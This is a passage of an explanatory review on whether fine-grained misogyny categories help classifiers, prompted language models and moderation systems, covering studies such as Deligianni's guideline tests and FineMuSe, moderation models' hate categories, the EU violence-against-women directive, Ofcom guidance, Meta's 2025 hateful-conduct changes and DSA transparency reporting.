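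Most schemes also put all non-misogynistic posts in a single class. By the same reasoning, it might help to label the types that resemble misogyny, which few datasets do. Guest and colleagues labelled non-misogynistic personal attacks and counter speech, but found few examples of either.

Fine labels should help most when data are scarce, but in misogyny research the categories are then too small to learn. The image collections that Chen and colleagues used have thousands of pictures and reliable labels, because people rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat. With more data, the yes-or-no task may not need sub-category labels. In *RA-DPO*, GPT-4o trained on a random half of the 5,536 training posts got an F1 of 0.814, against 0.821 with all of them.

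All of this is evidence by analogy. Pirovano and colleagues tested simple networks and left transformers, the type of model that most language systems use, for future work.

### Carrying over to other data

Finer labels might also help a detector on posts from another platform or another team's dataset. The argument is that a detector that has learned several kinds of sexism will depend less on the particular insults common in its training data. Researchers could test this by training two detectors on one dataset, one with the categories and one without, and comparing their yes-or-no scores on a different dataset. None of the competition systems described here went through this test, because their builders scored them on the competition's own comments.

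Some teams added labels from other datasets to improve their competition scores. Chernyshev and colleagues gave each outside dataset its own output, so the model could learn from several sets of categories without anyone converting one into another. The outside data included the 2018 Evalita tweets, Guest and colleagues' Reddit entries and the tweets that Samory and colleagues relabelled. They found that combining the competition's own two sets of categories improved scores, but the effect of adding other datasets was so arbitrary that they could draw no conclusion from it. Adding data in other languages lowered scores considerably.

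In *CL-UZH at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Goldzycher (2023) built a model that receives a post, a description of one label and the name of the dataset the label comes from, and answers whether the label fits the post. This turns every labelling scheme into a series of yes-or-no questions, and the label descriptions give the model information about how the schemes relate. Goldzycher trained the model first on a range of related datasets and then on the competition data. It scored 0.859 on the yes-or-no task, 0.648 on four categories and 0.449 on eleven, clearly better than a standard model trained only on the competition data. The improvement could come from the extra posts, the label descriptions or the finer categories, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

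Finer labels may also transfer poorly between datasets. Yin and Zubiaga found that detectors generalise better across datasets with broad labels. Vidgen and Derczynski add that two teams can apply the same scheme so differently that their data are incompatible. A scheme with more categories gives teams more distinctions to apply differently.

Categories do have one practical advantage when definitions change. A team using the competition data to build a detector for a platform that tolerates casual slurs can mark the 637 training comments in that category as harmless and retrain. With only a yes-or-no label, the team would have to reread all 3,398 sexist comments to find them. The result depends on how consistently annotators separated casual slurs from real attacks, which is one of the pairs the classifiers confused most.

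## Do category definitions help large language models detect misogyny?

When a platform changes its rules, it has to retrain a classifier, but it can give a large language model new instructions. The operator writes a definition of misogyny into the prompt (the text the model receives), adds a post and asks for a label. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no labelled examples, and few-shot prompting if it contains a handful. A taxonomy can therefore serve as instructions even if its categories have too few posts to train a classifier.

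*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic comments, gives a prompt whose definition of sexism covers belittling women, treating them unfairly, spreading stereotypes and excusing harm. The model must answer yes or no, so its answer doesn't show which of these forms it found.

Definitions do change what models flag. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how people labelled the test posts.

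### Two sets of guidelines tested on three sets of texts

Deligianni and colleagues tested whether definitions help models detect misogyny by giving them no guidelines, Guest and colleagues' 2021 Reddit guidelines, or a new set. The new guidelines focus on beliefs instead of intentions and cover seven concepts, including benevolent sexism and backlash. Another is internalised misogyny, so a remark can be misogynistic even if a woman wrote it. Guest and colleagues' guidelines mention feminists as targets but don't describe backlash, and they don't count homophobic insults to men as misogyny.

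The team used three sets of texts:

- Guest and colleagues' Reddit data, in which about one text in ten is misogynistic.
- About 520 new Reddit posts, 43% of them misogynistic, which the team's annotators had labelled under the new guidelines. Half came from r/MensRights. The rest came from r/Feminism, r/LeftWingMaleAdvocates and r/againstmensrights, which discuss many of the same subjects from other positions.
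- 93 sentences based on Glick and Fiske's Ambivalent Sexism Inventory: 36 hostile, 36 benevolent and 21 not misogynistic. The team paraphrased the 22 original statements and reversed the meaning of some. The inventory's own scoring supplied the right answers.

The models were Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and Qwen2, all of which researchers can download. The table gives macro F1.

| Texts | Model | No guidelines | 2021 guidelines | New guidelines |
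|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 Reddit data | Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| | Qwen2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| New Reddit posts | Llama 3.3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| | Qwen2 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Inventory sentences | Llama 3.3 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| | Qwen2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

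On both sets of Reddit data, every model scored best with the guidelines the annotators had used. The 2021 guidelines gave worse results than no guidelines on the new posts and the inventory sentences. Llama 3.3 did best on the inventory sentences with no guidelines. Deligianni and colleagues conclude that their scheme is better at classifying misogynistic texts on all three sets. The scores support a narrower conclusion, that guidelines move a model towards the judgement of the people who wrote them.

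The inventory test favours the new guidelines because both draw on the same theory. One example in the guidelines, "Women need men to protect them", is close to an item in the questionnaire. The test also has only 21 harmless sentences, so one error changes recall for that class by almost five percentage points.

### Which texts the guidelines affected

Deligianni and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to see which texts the guidelines helped with. For each set of guidelines, the model estimates the effect on the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. It gives one estimate for harmless texts and a further factor for misogynistic texts, and multiplying the two gives the effect on misogynistic texts. For the 2021 guidelines on the 2021 data, that is 10.59 × 0.05, or about 0.5, so the odds of a right answer on a misogynistic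 text roughly halved. Deligianni and colleagues treat 0.05 as the whole effect and report a 95% fall, which is too large.

The table gives the change in the odds of a right answer compared with no guidelines. A value above 1 is an improvement.

| Texts | Class | 2021 guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 Reddit data | Harmless | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| | Misogynistic | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| New Reddit posts | Harmless | 2.3 | 1.0 |
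| | Misogynistic | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Inventory sentences | Harmless | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| | Misogynistic | 0.3 | 1.7 |

On the Reddit data, the 2021 guidelines made the models less likely to flag a post. This helps when nine texts in ten are harmless, because most of the possible errors are false alarms, but it hurts when nearly half the posts are misogynistic and many are subtle. The better evidence for the new guidelines is that they led the models to detect more misogyny without raising more false alarms.

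The F1 scores on the 2021 data may be unreliable. Deligianni and colleagues count 699 misogynistic texts, but the dataset has only about 517 misogynistic entries, with 699 labels among them, so comments with several labels probably appear several times. The scores also conflict with the results of the statistical model. To reach its reported macro precision of 0.91 without guidelines, Mistral can have wrongly flagged at most about 200 of the roughly 5,800 harmless texts. It would then have classified harmless texts more accurately than misogynistic ones, but according to the statistical model, misogynistic texts were easier to classify without guidelines. The scores of the other two language models conflict with the statistical results in the same way.

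The experiment also provides little evidence about sub-categories, because all the answers were binary and couldn't show whether the models could tell a pejorative from derogation. The team didn't test a short, broad definition without the list of concepts, which might have worked just as well. The models read summaries instead of the full guidelines. Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, condensed each set to at most 600 tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers checked the summaries. Different summaries might have produced different scores. The three models tested date from 2024, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

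### Had the models already seen the test posts?

Guest and colleagues' data have been public since 2021, so the web text used to train the three models could include the comments and perhaps the labels. A model that had memorised some of the labels would score well on those comments without understanding them. Deligianni and colleagues did not check for memorisation.

Without guidelines, two of the models scored 0.90 on the old data, while all three scored about 0.5 on posts whose labels were not yet public, which is consistent with memorisation. But the new posts are probably harder, since forums on opposite sides of an argument use much of the same vocabulary. Deligianni and colleagues offer another explanation, that the models have learned a mainstream view of misogyny, which is closer to the 2021 guidelines than to their own guidelines.

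Psychologists have reprinted the inventory's statements since 1996, so they were almost certainly in the models' training data, yet the models scored only 0.65 to 0.77 without guidelines. Having a text in its training data doesn't guarantee that a model will give it the expected label.

Researchers can check for memorisation by testing a model on posts written after its training ended, or by rewording old posts and seeing whether its score falls. Neither check requires a new taxonomy, and researchers can reword the posts in any public dataset.

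### Longer definitions and background reading

Some evidence suggests that fuller definitions help. De Grazia and colleagues report that in their earlier work on *MuSeD*, both people and language models detected sexism in videos better with an extended definition than with a simple one. The extended definition named forms of sexism such as stereotyping and the denial of inequality.

Adding theory to the prompt can also make detection worse. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether background reading helps a small Llama model recognise implicit misogyny. For each post, a program searched one of three sources for relevant passages and added them to the prompt. The sources were Wikipedia, a slang dictionary, and a pair of feminist books, including Manne's *Down Girl*.

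| Texts | No background | Wikipedia | Slang | Feminist books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 Italian Facebook comments, with news headlines | 0.891 | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.923 |
| 2,344 English messages | 0.966 | 0.962 | 0.806 | 0.723 |

The figures show recall, and each Italian figure is the best result for its source. The feminist books raised recall slightly on the Italian comments but lowered it by 24 points on the English messages. The English messages contain more slurs and stock jokes about women, which the model already recognised nearly every time. Passages of theory may have distracted it from these obvious signs, but Crescenzi and colleagues changed both the language and the dataset, so the cause is uncertain.

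Every text in both sets is misogynistic, so the test can't measure false alarms, and a program that flagged everything would score 1.0. The benefit for explanations is clearer. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which system had written each explanation, preferred the ones that drew on background reading.

Showing the model the headline above an Italian comment also raised recall, from 0.771 to 0.891, when the instructions were in English. Guest and colleagues similarly found in their error analysis that some comments made sense only when read with earlier ones.

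### Can models name the kind of sexism?

Recent studies have asked models for categories as well as a yes-or-no answer. De Grazia and colleagues' FineMuSe dataset contains 828 Spanish-language videos: 367 from TikTok, 33 from BitChute, a video site with little moderation, and 428 from YouTube Shorts. Its labels have three levels. Annotators first decide whether a video is sexist. A sexist video then gets one or more of four labels:

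- stereotypes
- denial of inequality and rejection of feminism
- discrimination based on sexual orientation or gender identity
- objectification

A video that isn't sexist can be counter-speech, a report of sexist experiences, or neither. At the third level, annotators mark irony and humour in either group. The scheme covers prejudice against LGBTQ+ people as well as women, so it is broader than misogyny.

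De Grazia and colleagues gave models video transcripts, with or without still frames, and no training examples. The table gives accuracy for the yes-or-no question and macro F1 for the four categories. The first figure in each cell is for TikTok and BitChute, and the second is for YouTube Shorts.

| Model | Sexist or not (accuracy, %) | Four categories (macro F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50.0 / 50.0 | 31.7 / 35.4 |
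| GPT-4o, text only | 78.0 / 76.9 | 62.1 / 63.2 |
| GPT-4o, text and frames | 79.5 / 78.1 | 65.3 / 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text only | 85.0 / 80.8 | 51.6 / 52.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text and frames | 85.8 / 83.6 | 67.5 / 72.8 |

Adding video frames improved Claude's yes-or-no accuracy by less than three points but its category score by 16 to 21 points, so a yes-or-no test alone would have made the frames look almost irrelevant. Memorised labels can't explain these results, because De Grazia and colleagues collected the YouTube videos in April and May 2025, after the release of both models, and labelled them later.

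Objectification was the hardest category. In one video, the narrator tells men to cultivate a cold, calculating gaze while the pictures show a hypersexualised woman's body. Claude recognised the stereotype in the words but missed the objectification in the pictures. Human annotators also found the category difficult, with a kappa of −0.01 to 0.49, depending on the team and the part of the dataset, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 for the yes-or-no question. The category is rare in the dataset, so its scores are uncertain.

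De Grazia and colleagues also had annotators rate explanations for 100 videos without knowing whether a person or Claude had written them. The ratings were similar, and only one of the three raters significantly preferred the human explanations on any measure.

Historical speeches are harder to label. Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later Anthropic model, definitions of hostile and benevolent sexism, each with three subtypes. The model had to support every label with an exact quotation from the speech. On 300 speeches that two researchers also labelled, the researchers found sexism in 66 and Claude in 39. Claude was right in 77% to 86% of the cases it flagged but found only 43% to 46% of those the researchers marked, so any count based on its labels will be too low.

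The categories still showed differences in the type of sexism that a yes-or-no label would have hidden. Among the speeches Claude judged relevant, 21% of those supporting women's political rights contained sexism, nearly all of it benevolent. Of those opposing these rights, 54% contained sexism, often both hostile and benevolent. In 1992, for instance, Ian Paisley welcomed a female Speaker by praising women's "tenderness". A binary label would put that remark in the same class as an MP's complaint in 1905 that women were "nervous, emotional". Claude detected the two types about equally well, so its errors probably don't explain the difference between supporters and opponents.

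*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026) used the newest models in these studies, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3, to sort 867 Facebook comments about a Polish celebrity into misogyny, stereotyping and neutral. The prompt defined misogyny as hostility, hatred or contempt towards women, often used to punish them for leaving traditional roles, a definition that resembles Manne's account. It defined stereotyping as attributing rigid negative traits to a whole group. An expert chose the label for comments on which the models disagreed.

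An expert also labelled 100 comments without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.5 matched 79% of these labels (kappa 0.60) and Grok 4.3 matched 73% (kappa 0.53). Both models agreed better with the final labels once Gajewska merged misogyny and stereotyping, so some of their errors came from confusing the two. People and trained classifiers have the same kind of difficulty with neighbouring categories.

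Gajewska then trained smaller models on the labels. The best, a Polish safety classifier called HerBERT-Guard, reached a macro F1 of 0.742 on the three classes and an accuracy of 78%. Gajewska says that it outperformed GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, but the classifier was tested on different comments from those two models, which had also supplied most of its training labels. Only 44 comments in the dataset are stereotyping, and about nine of those are in the test set.

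None of these three studies ran the same model with and without category definitions, so they show how well models can apply such definitions but not how much the definitions help.

### Speech that opposes sexism

Someone who condemns a sexist remark often repeats its words. Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, tested whether language models could tell sexist tweets about women MPs in the United Kingdom from anti-sexist ones. They collected tweets around political events in 2022, including a newspaper story claiming that Angela Rayner crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract Boris Johnson. People labelled 1,343 tweets as sexist, anti-sexist or neither.

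Dutta and Banducci tried five small open models with four styles of prompt. Mistral 7B with a plain zero-shot prompt had the best macro F1, at 54%. Adding more information about the categories reduced that model's score to 49%, and adding examples reduced it to 48%. Other models improved with more instructions, so no style of prompt was best for every model.

The models labelled far too many tweets sexist, and they often made this mistake with anti-sexist tweets. One tweet said that many Conservatives were so afraid of a woman MP that they had "resorted to misogynist slurs". A model labelled it sexist, although the tweet criticises the slurs. A model also made the opposite error, taking the sarcastic reply "But she is the right gender" as support for women. The models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so a platform couldn't use their confidence to decide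 which posts to send to a human reviewer.

Three people labelled each of 510 tweets, and Dutta and Banducci kept the label with the fewest votes, an unusual choice meant to preserve minority views. If two annotators chose "neither" and one chose "sexist", the tweet was labelled sexist, so a model could agree with most of the annotators and still be marked wrong. One person labelled each of the other 833 tweets. Even with a rule that favours the rarer labels, the models predicted more sexism than the labels contained. This is good evidence that these five models, the largest with about eight billion parameters, over-flag sexism, but weak evidence about current models.

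FineMuSe has labels for counter-speech and reports of sexism, but De Grazia and colleagues tested the models only on the four sexist categories. Their results don't show whether larger models avoid this mistake.

The definition itself can also lead a model to flag content that condemns sexism. Fasulo and colleagues describe the rules of EXIST 2026, under which a meme counts as sexist if it depicts a sexist situation or endorses sexist behaviour. A separate label then records whether the meme is "direct" (sexist in its own right) or "judgemental" (showing sexism in order to condemn it). A model given only the yes-or-no definition could flag a feminist meme and be right under those rules. *MEMEWEAVER* (2026) uses the competition's definitions in its prompts and asks for a single answer of "sexist" or "non-sexist".

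Instructions can include exceptions. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), a method for learning detailed rules produced one that treats counter-speech condemning bigotry as normal, unless it includes racial slurs or calls to exclude a group. The full set of rules reached a macro F1 of 68% on a three-class hate-speech dataset, but that score doesn't show how much the counter-speech exception helped.

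### Where moderation models put misogyny

Moderation models are language models adapted to check text against a safety policy. They usually put misogyny in a broad hate category. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined four of them.

| Model | Where misogyny would fall | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | "Hate", one of 14 hazard categories, for content that demeans people over personal characteristics | Safe or unsafe, with a category |
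| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | "Hate", which names gender, or "harassment", which covers any target | A score for each category |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | "Hate speech", which covers identity and protected attributes | The probability that a text breaks the policy |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | "Toxic language and hate speech", which has no definition | Harmful or not, without a category |

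None of these models has a category for misogyny, so a hate label could mean misogyny, racism or religious hatred. Misogynistic posts may also fall into several categories. Under Llama Guard 3, a threat of rape could fall under sex-related crimes and a claim that women are stupid under hate. The labels for the social network Bluesky in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) are similarly broad. They include "intolerant", for discrimination against any protected group, and "rude".

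A classifier with a broad hate category can do well on harmful posts in general and still miss misogyny. Gajewska tested two Polish safety classifiers without further training. Bielik-Guard, whose hate category includes discrimination by gender, had an F1 of 0.875 on general harmful posts but only 0.632 on misogyny. HerBERT-Guard's F1 fell from 0.749 to 0.686. But the misogyny data may be harder to classify, since even a model trained on them reached only about 0.76.

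Giving a model separate labels for each target doesn't guarantee that it will use them. *GMP* (2026), a test of moderation with posts that break several rules at once, includes a joke that attacks people over both religion and gender. GPT-5 labelled it as religion and sexual content but left out gender. This is a single example, but it shows how abuse of women can go uncounted when a post also attacks another group.

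Chance and Chang also tested whether definitions improve decisions about slurs. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, including 100 with a slur for women. The models had to decide whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning that members of the group were using the word with pride or affection. Chance and Chang then compared the models' answers with those of people from the communities concerned. Agreement was highest for the slur against women, but kappa for all three slurs together was between −0.10 and 0.30.

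Adding definitions of derogatory and reclaimed use improved some models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma's F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language was allowed. But the statement lowered the model's scores for both derogatory and reclaimed posts, so it would also let more abuse through. The models that could explain their answers repeated the wording of the definitions whichever label they chose, so an explanation that cites a category is weak evidence that the definition led the model to its decision.

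Some newer moderation models let the operator replace the built-in categories. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one that takes either a written policy or a custom taxonomy in its prompt. Its F1 on custom policies ranged from 0.84 to 0.91 across four subjects, including finance and tax. A platform could give it the four categories from the 2021 Reddit guidelines, but those tests don't show how well it would separate derogation from a gendered personal attack.

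## What can moderators and regulators do with finer categories?

A detector's score measures how likely a post is to be misogynistic, not how serious it is. A detector might give a common slur a score of 0.98 and a politely worded threat 0.70, because the slur is easier to recognise. A platform that acted on the score alone would remove the slur at once and leave the threat in a queue. With finer categories, the platform could send the threat to the police or to reviewers who handle urgent cases, remove the slur, show a degrading stereotype to fewer people and leave a patronising compliment alone.

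Platforms already choose between many responses, including removing a post, demoting it, restricting it by age, labelling it and suspending the account. The European Commission's *API and Schema* page lists these options for the public database where platforms operating in the European Union must report their moderation decisions.

Classifiers make some of these distinctions better than others. In the competition run by Kirk and colleagues, the best classifiers identified threats fairly well but often confused derogation with animosity. A platform might want to remove derogation but tolerate animosity, so this confusion matters. The categories also have to match the rules that moderators enforce, and many don't.

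### Offences in the EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024) requires member states to make several kinds of online abuse a crime. Article 7, on cyber harassment, covers four:

- repeatedly or continuously threatening someone, at least where the threats are of criminal offences and are likely to make the person seriously fear for their own safety or that of dependants
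- joining others in public threats or insults that are likely to cause a person serious psychological harm
- sending someone unsolicited pictures of genitals, where this is likely to cause serious psychological harm
- publishing someone's personal data without consent in order to incite others to harm them, known as doxing

Article 8 covers intentional public incitement to violence or hatred against a group defined by gender or a member of such a group. Countries may choose to punish only incitement that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order. The maximum prison sentence must be at least a year for all of these offences except sending the pictures. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, countries have until 14 June 2027 to comply.

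Kirk and colleagues separate threats of harm from incitement, which roughly matches the distinction between Articles 7 and 8. Guest and colleagues label both "threatening language", so a prosecutor using their labels would have to separate them by hand.

A label on a single post cannot establish either offence, because both depend on facts outside the text. One message saying "I'll hit her" is not cyber harassment under Article 7, which requires threats to be repeated or continuous, though national law may be stricter. Fifty people calling a woman an idiot on the same afternoon might be committing the offence, even if nobody mentions her gender. Guest and colleagues' category for non-misogynistic personal attacks would cover those insults, and a program could combine the labels with times, accounts and targets to find group attacks.

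*ALTO* (2026), a corpus of gender-based abuse from Africa and the Levant, has categories much closer to criminal offences. One covers threatening to reveal someone's private information or encouraging others to do so. But the directive's doxing offence requires somebody to publish the data, and Article 9 makes it a crime to incite some of the other offences but not doxing. In one example from the corpus, a user wishes that someone would release the information he has. That post fits the category but probably breaks no rule that the directive requires, although repeated threats to publish could count as harassment.

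### Ofcom's guidance

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives platforms legal duties concerning illegal content and content harmful to children. It also requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to produce guidance on harms that disproportionately affect women and girls. Ofcom's *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025) announced the final guidance, which covers misogynistic abuse, pile-ons (many people attacking one target), stalking and intimate image abuse.

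Ofcom's guidance is voluntary. In an open letter, *A safer life online for women and girls* (2025), chief executive Melanie Dawes urged all firms to follow it. Ofcom also plans to publish a report on how individual companies respond, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* (2025).

In its February 2025 draft guidance, Ofcom defined online misogyny as content that "actively encourages or cements misogynistic ideas or behaviours". That definition could cover slurs, derogation and objectification, and a strict reader might include benevolent sexism. A platform following the guidance would therefore gain little from separating derogation from pejoratives. It would gain more from separating threats from stereotypes, because a threat may be illegal content, which the Act requires it to deal with. Ofcom's consultation document *A safer life online for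 women and girls* acknowledges that misogynistic speech is often legal but argues that at scale it can normalise harmful beliefs.

### Meta's policy on hateful conduct

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, resembles a research taxonomy because it lists kinds of statement, grouped into two tiers. The more severe tier includes slurs, comparisons of people to animals or microbes, and hopes that they fall ill or die. The second tier includes insults, calls for exclusion and some swearing. A separate policy covers serious threats and calls for violence.

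Meta rewrote the policy on 7 January 2025. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Meta's own marked-up text shows what changed for women:

- Meta deleted "women as household objects or property" from its examples of dehumanising speech.
- It deleted "I believe that males are superior to females" from its examples of forbidden statements of inferiority.
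- It deleted expressions of hate, such as "I hate", from the list of forbidden expressions of contempt.
- It added permission to argue that women should not hold military, police or teaching jobs.

Sharma (2025), in *Meta's recent changes to its hateful conduct community standards*, concludes that users may now call women property. Meta deleted that example from its list of banned statements, which doesn't necessarily permit the statement. But Meta kept the ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment by moving it to another list, and did not do the same for women. Sharma also argues that the changes put Meta in breach of the Online Safety Act. That argument is weaker for lawful posts seen only by adults, because the Act's main duties concern illegal content and children.

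The table compares research categories with the directive and with Meta's current policy. Any of these kinds of speech could also fall under Article 8 if it amounted to incitement to hatred.

| Kind of speech | Closest offence in the directive | Closest rule at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Threat against a woman | Cyber harassment, if repeated and likely to cause serious fear | Separate policy on violence |
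| Call for violence against women | Cyber incitement, if public and intentional | Separate policy on violence |
| Misogynistic pejorative | None for a single use | Tier 1, if the word meets Meta's definition of a slur |
| Gendered personal attack | Cyber harassment, if part of a harmful group attack | Tier 2, if it targets her because of her sex |
| "Women are less intelligent than men" | None | Tier 2, as an insult about mental characteristics |
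| "Women are property" | None | None listed since January 2025 |
| "Women shouldn't be allowed to vote" | None | Tier 2, as political exclusion |
| "Women shouldn't be teachers" | None | Expressly allowed |
| "Women have it easier than men these days" | None | None |
| "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" | None | None |

Neither document has a rule that covers benevolent sexism or most neosexism. Abuse of feminists may also fall outside Meta's policy because feminism is not one of its protected characteristics, although most research definitions of misogyny include such abuse.

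Some research categories contain both speech that Meta forbids and speech that it permits. Kirk and colleagues' category of dehumanising attacks and sexual objectification covers comparisons to animals, which Meta forbids, and comparisons to objects, which it no longer lists. Their category of support for systemic discrimination includes the posts about voting and about teaching. A team adapting the dataset to Meta's policy would have to split these two categories by rereading the 654 comments in them.

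### Giving the category as a reason

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell users about moderation decisions and explain them, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. With finer categories, a service could tell a user that a post broke its rule against insults about women's intelligence, which is easier to understand and to challenge than being told only that the post broke the rules.

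There is evidence that explaining moderation decisions affects users, but it isn't specific to misogyny. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which clear explanations increased trust, while pointing people to general guidelines made moderation seem less fair. The paper also analyzes 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Longer explanations were associated with less later rule-breaking after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones, such as harmful or illegal posts. Of the 480 interactions tested between wording and circumstances, 33 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The data are observational, so moderators may have written more to people who were likely to offend again.

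Telling moderators which rule a post breaks may not be enough. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third came with the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third had highlighted words labelled by role, such as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison".

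| Explanation | Change in time per post | What moderators did with it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | 0.02 seconds slower (no significant effect) | 8% used it consistently, 80% only when in doubt |
| Highlighted and labelled words | 1.34 seconds faster (7.4%) | 60% used it consistently, 32% only when in doubt |

Accuracy did not change significantly in either case. A sub-category alone resembles the first kind of explanation, while Guest and colleagues' labels, which come with highlighted words, are closer to the second. But the explanations in the experiment were based on human annotations, and Calabrese and colleagues set the share of wrong ones at only one in five. Half of the wrong explanations accompanied posts that broke no rule, and the other half gave the wrong reason for a real violation. The best program they knew of for producing such explanations had an F1 of only 53%, so a real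 system might have saved less time or none.

A platform can also make the right decision but give the wrong reason for it. Suppose it removes "Shut up, you stupid cow, or I'll come and find you" and cites its rule on insults rather than its rule on threats. As a result, nobody alerts the police, and the threat is missing from the platform's count of threats. Letting a post have several categories would reduce this problem, and a user who receives a specific reason can at least point out the error.

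Wrong reasons might also mislead reviewers. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) tested whether a language model's explanations lead people to bad decisions. According to Calabrese and colleagues, wrong explanations could persuade the crowdworkers in that study to change their minds about a post. The Snapchat moderators were no less accurate on hateful posts when the explanations were wrong, which suggests that experience gives some protection.

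### Counting each kind of abuse

Finer categories would let a regulator see whether threats are rising while slurs fall. The European Commission moved towards this on 1 July 2025, when it replaced the single keyword "gender-based violence" in the EU database with a category for cyber violence against women. The category has keywords for harassment, stalking, incitement, gendered disinformation and the sharing of intimate images, but none specifically for derogation or stereotypes.

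The keywords are optional, and the database does not contain the posts. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the category is therefore the main public evidence of which kind of rule a platform enforced. Outsiders can't check whether the platform chose the right category.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found that the data platforms report under the DSA don't yet support comparisons between them on subjects such as cyber violence. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* had presented the new reports as an easy way to make such comparisons. The researchers examined eight large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and 630 million entries in the DSA Transparency Database, and found problems at all eight. For example, YouTube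 reported 29.95 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content under its terms, but the database held only 0.17 million.

Even with complete records, errors between categories can create false trends. Suppose a platform carries 200 threats and 10,000 derogatory posts a month, and its classifier finds every threat but also labels 1% of the derogatory posts as threats. It will count 300 threats. If derogatory posts double and threats stay the same, the count rises to 400, an apparent increase of a third. Rare categories, such as threats, are the most vulnerable. A platform could correct for this by having people label a random sample of posts each month, including posts that the classifier assigned to other categories.

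Changing the categories also makes figures hard to compare over time. If Meta removed fewer posts calling women property after its January 2025 policy change, that would not show whether people were writing fewer of them. Freezing the categories isn't a solution, because they would miss new slang and new forms of abuse. The Commission publishes a table matching old labels to new ones, but older entries keep their old labels. Researchers could relabel a sample of old posts under each new scheme to see how much of a change in the figures comes from the definitions.

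### The risk of removing lawful speech

A detector that recognises more kinds of sexism will flag more lawful speech. Software already struggles to separate hate speech from other speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, in every language tested, fully automated moderation would either remove large amounts of harmless content or miss much of the hate. On average, 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores (the top 0.5%) were offensive but didn't target a protected group.

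Vague laws could make this worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that loose definitions in the directive could lead authorities to treat campaigns for sexual and reproductive rights as harassment. The directive partly addresses this by covering harassment only when it is likely to cause serious harm, and by requiring authorities to consider freedom of expression when they assess incitement. But a platform that fears penalties may remove borderline posts before a court applies those tests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation criticised Meta's new policy, but it also accuses Facebook of a long record of silencing marginalised people. Broader rules would therefore not necessarily protect the women they are meant for.

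Supporters of stronger moderation reply that abuse also suppresses speech. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *New Ofcom VAWG guidance is welcome but more is needed* (2025) describes a chilling effect on women's and girls' freedom of expression online, and the directive gives the silencing of women as one reason for its offences. This is a good argument for acting on threats and group attacks, but a much weaker one for acting on a remark about cherishing women, which is unlikely to drive anyone offline by itself.

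Finer categories let a platform act on some kinds of speech and only count or ignore others. Whether they reduce removals depends on the platform keeping those uses separate. A company that trains a detector to recognise benevolent sexism for research could later use it to delete posts, and users would have no way of knowing unless the company published which categories lead to which action.
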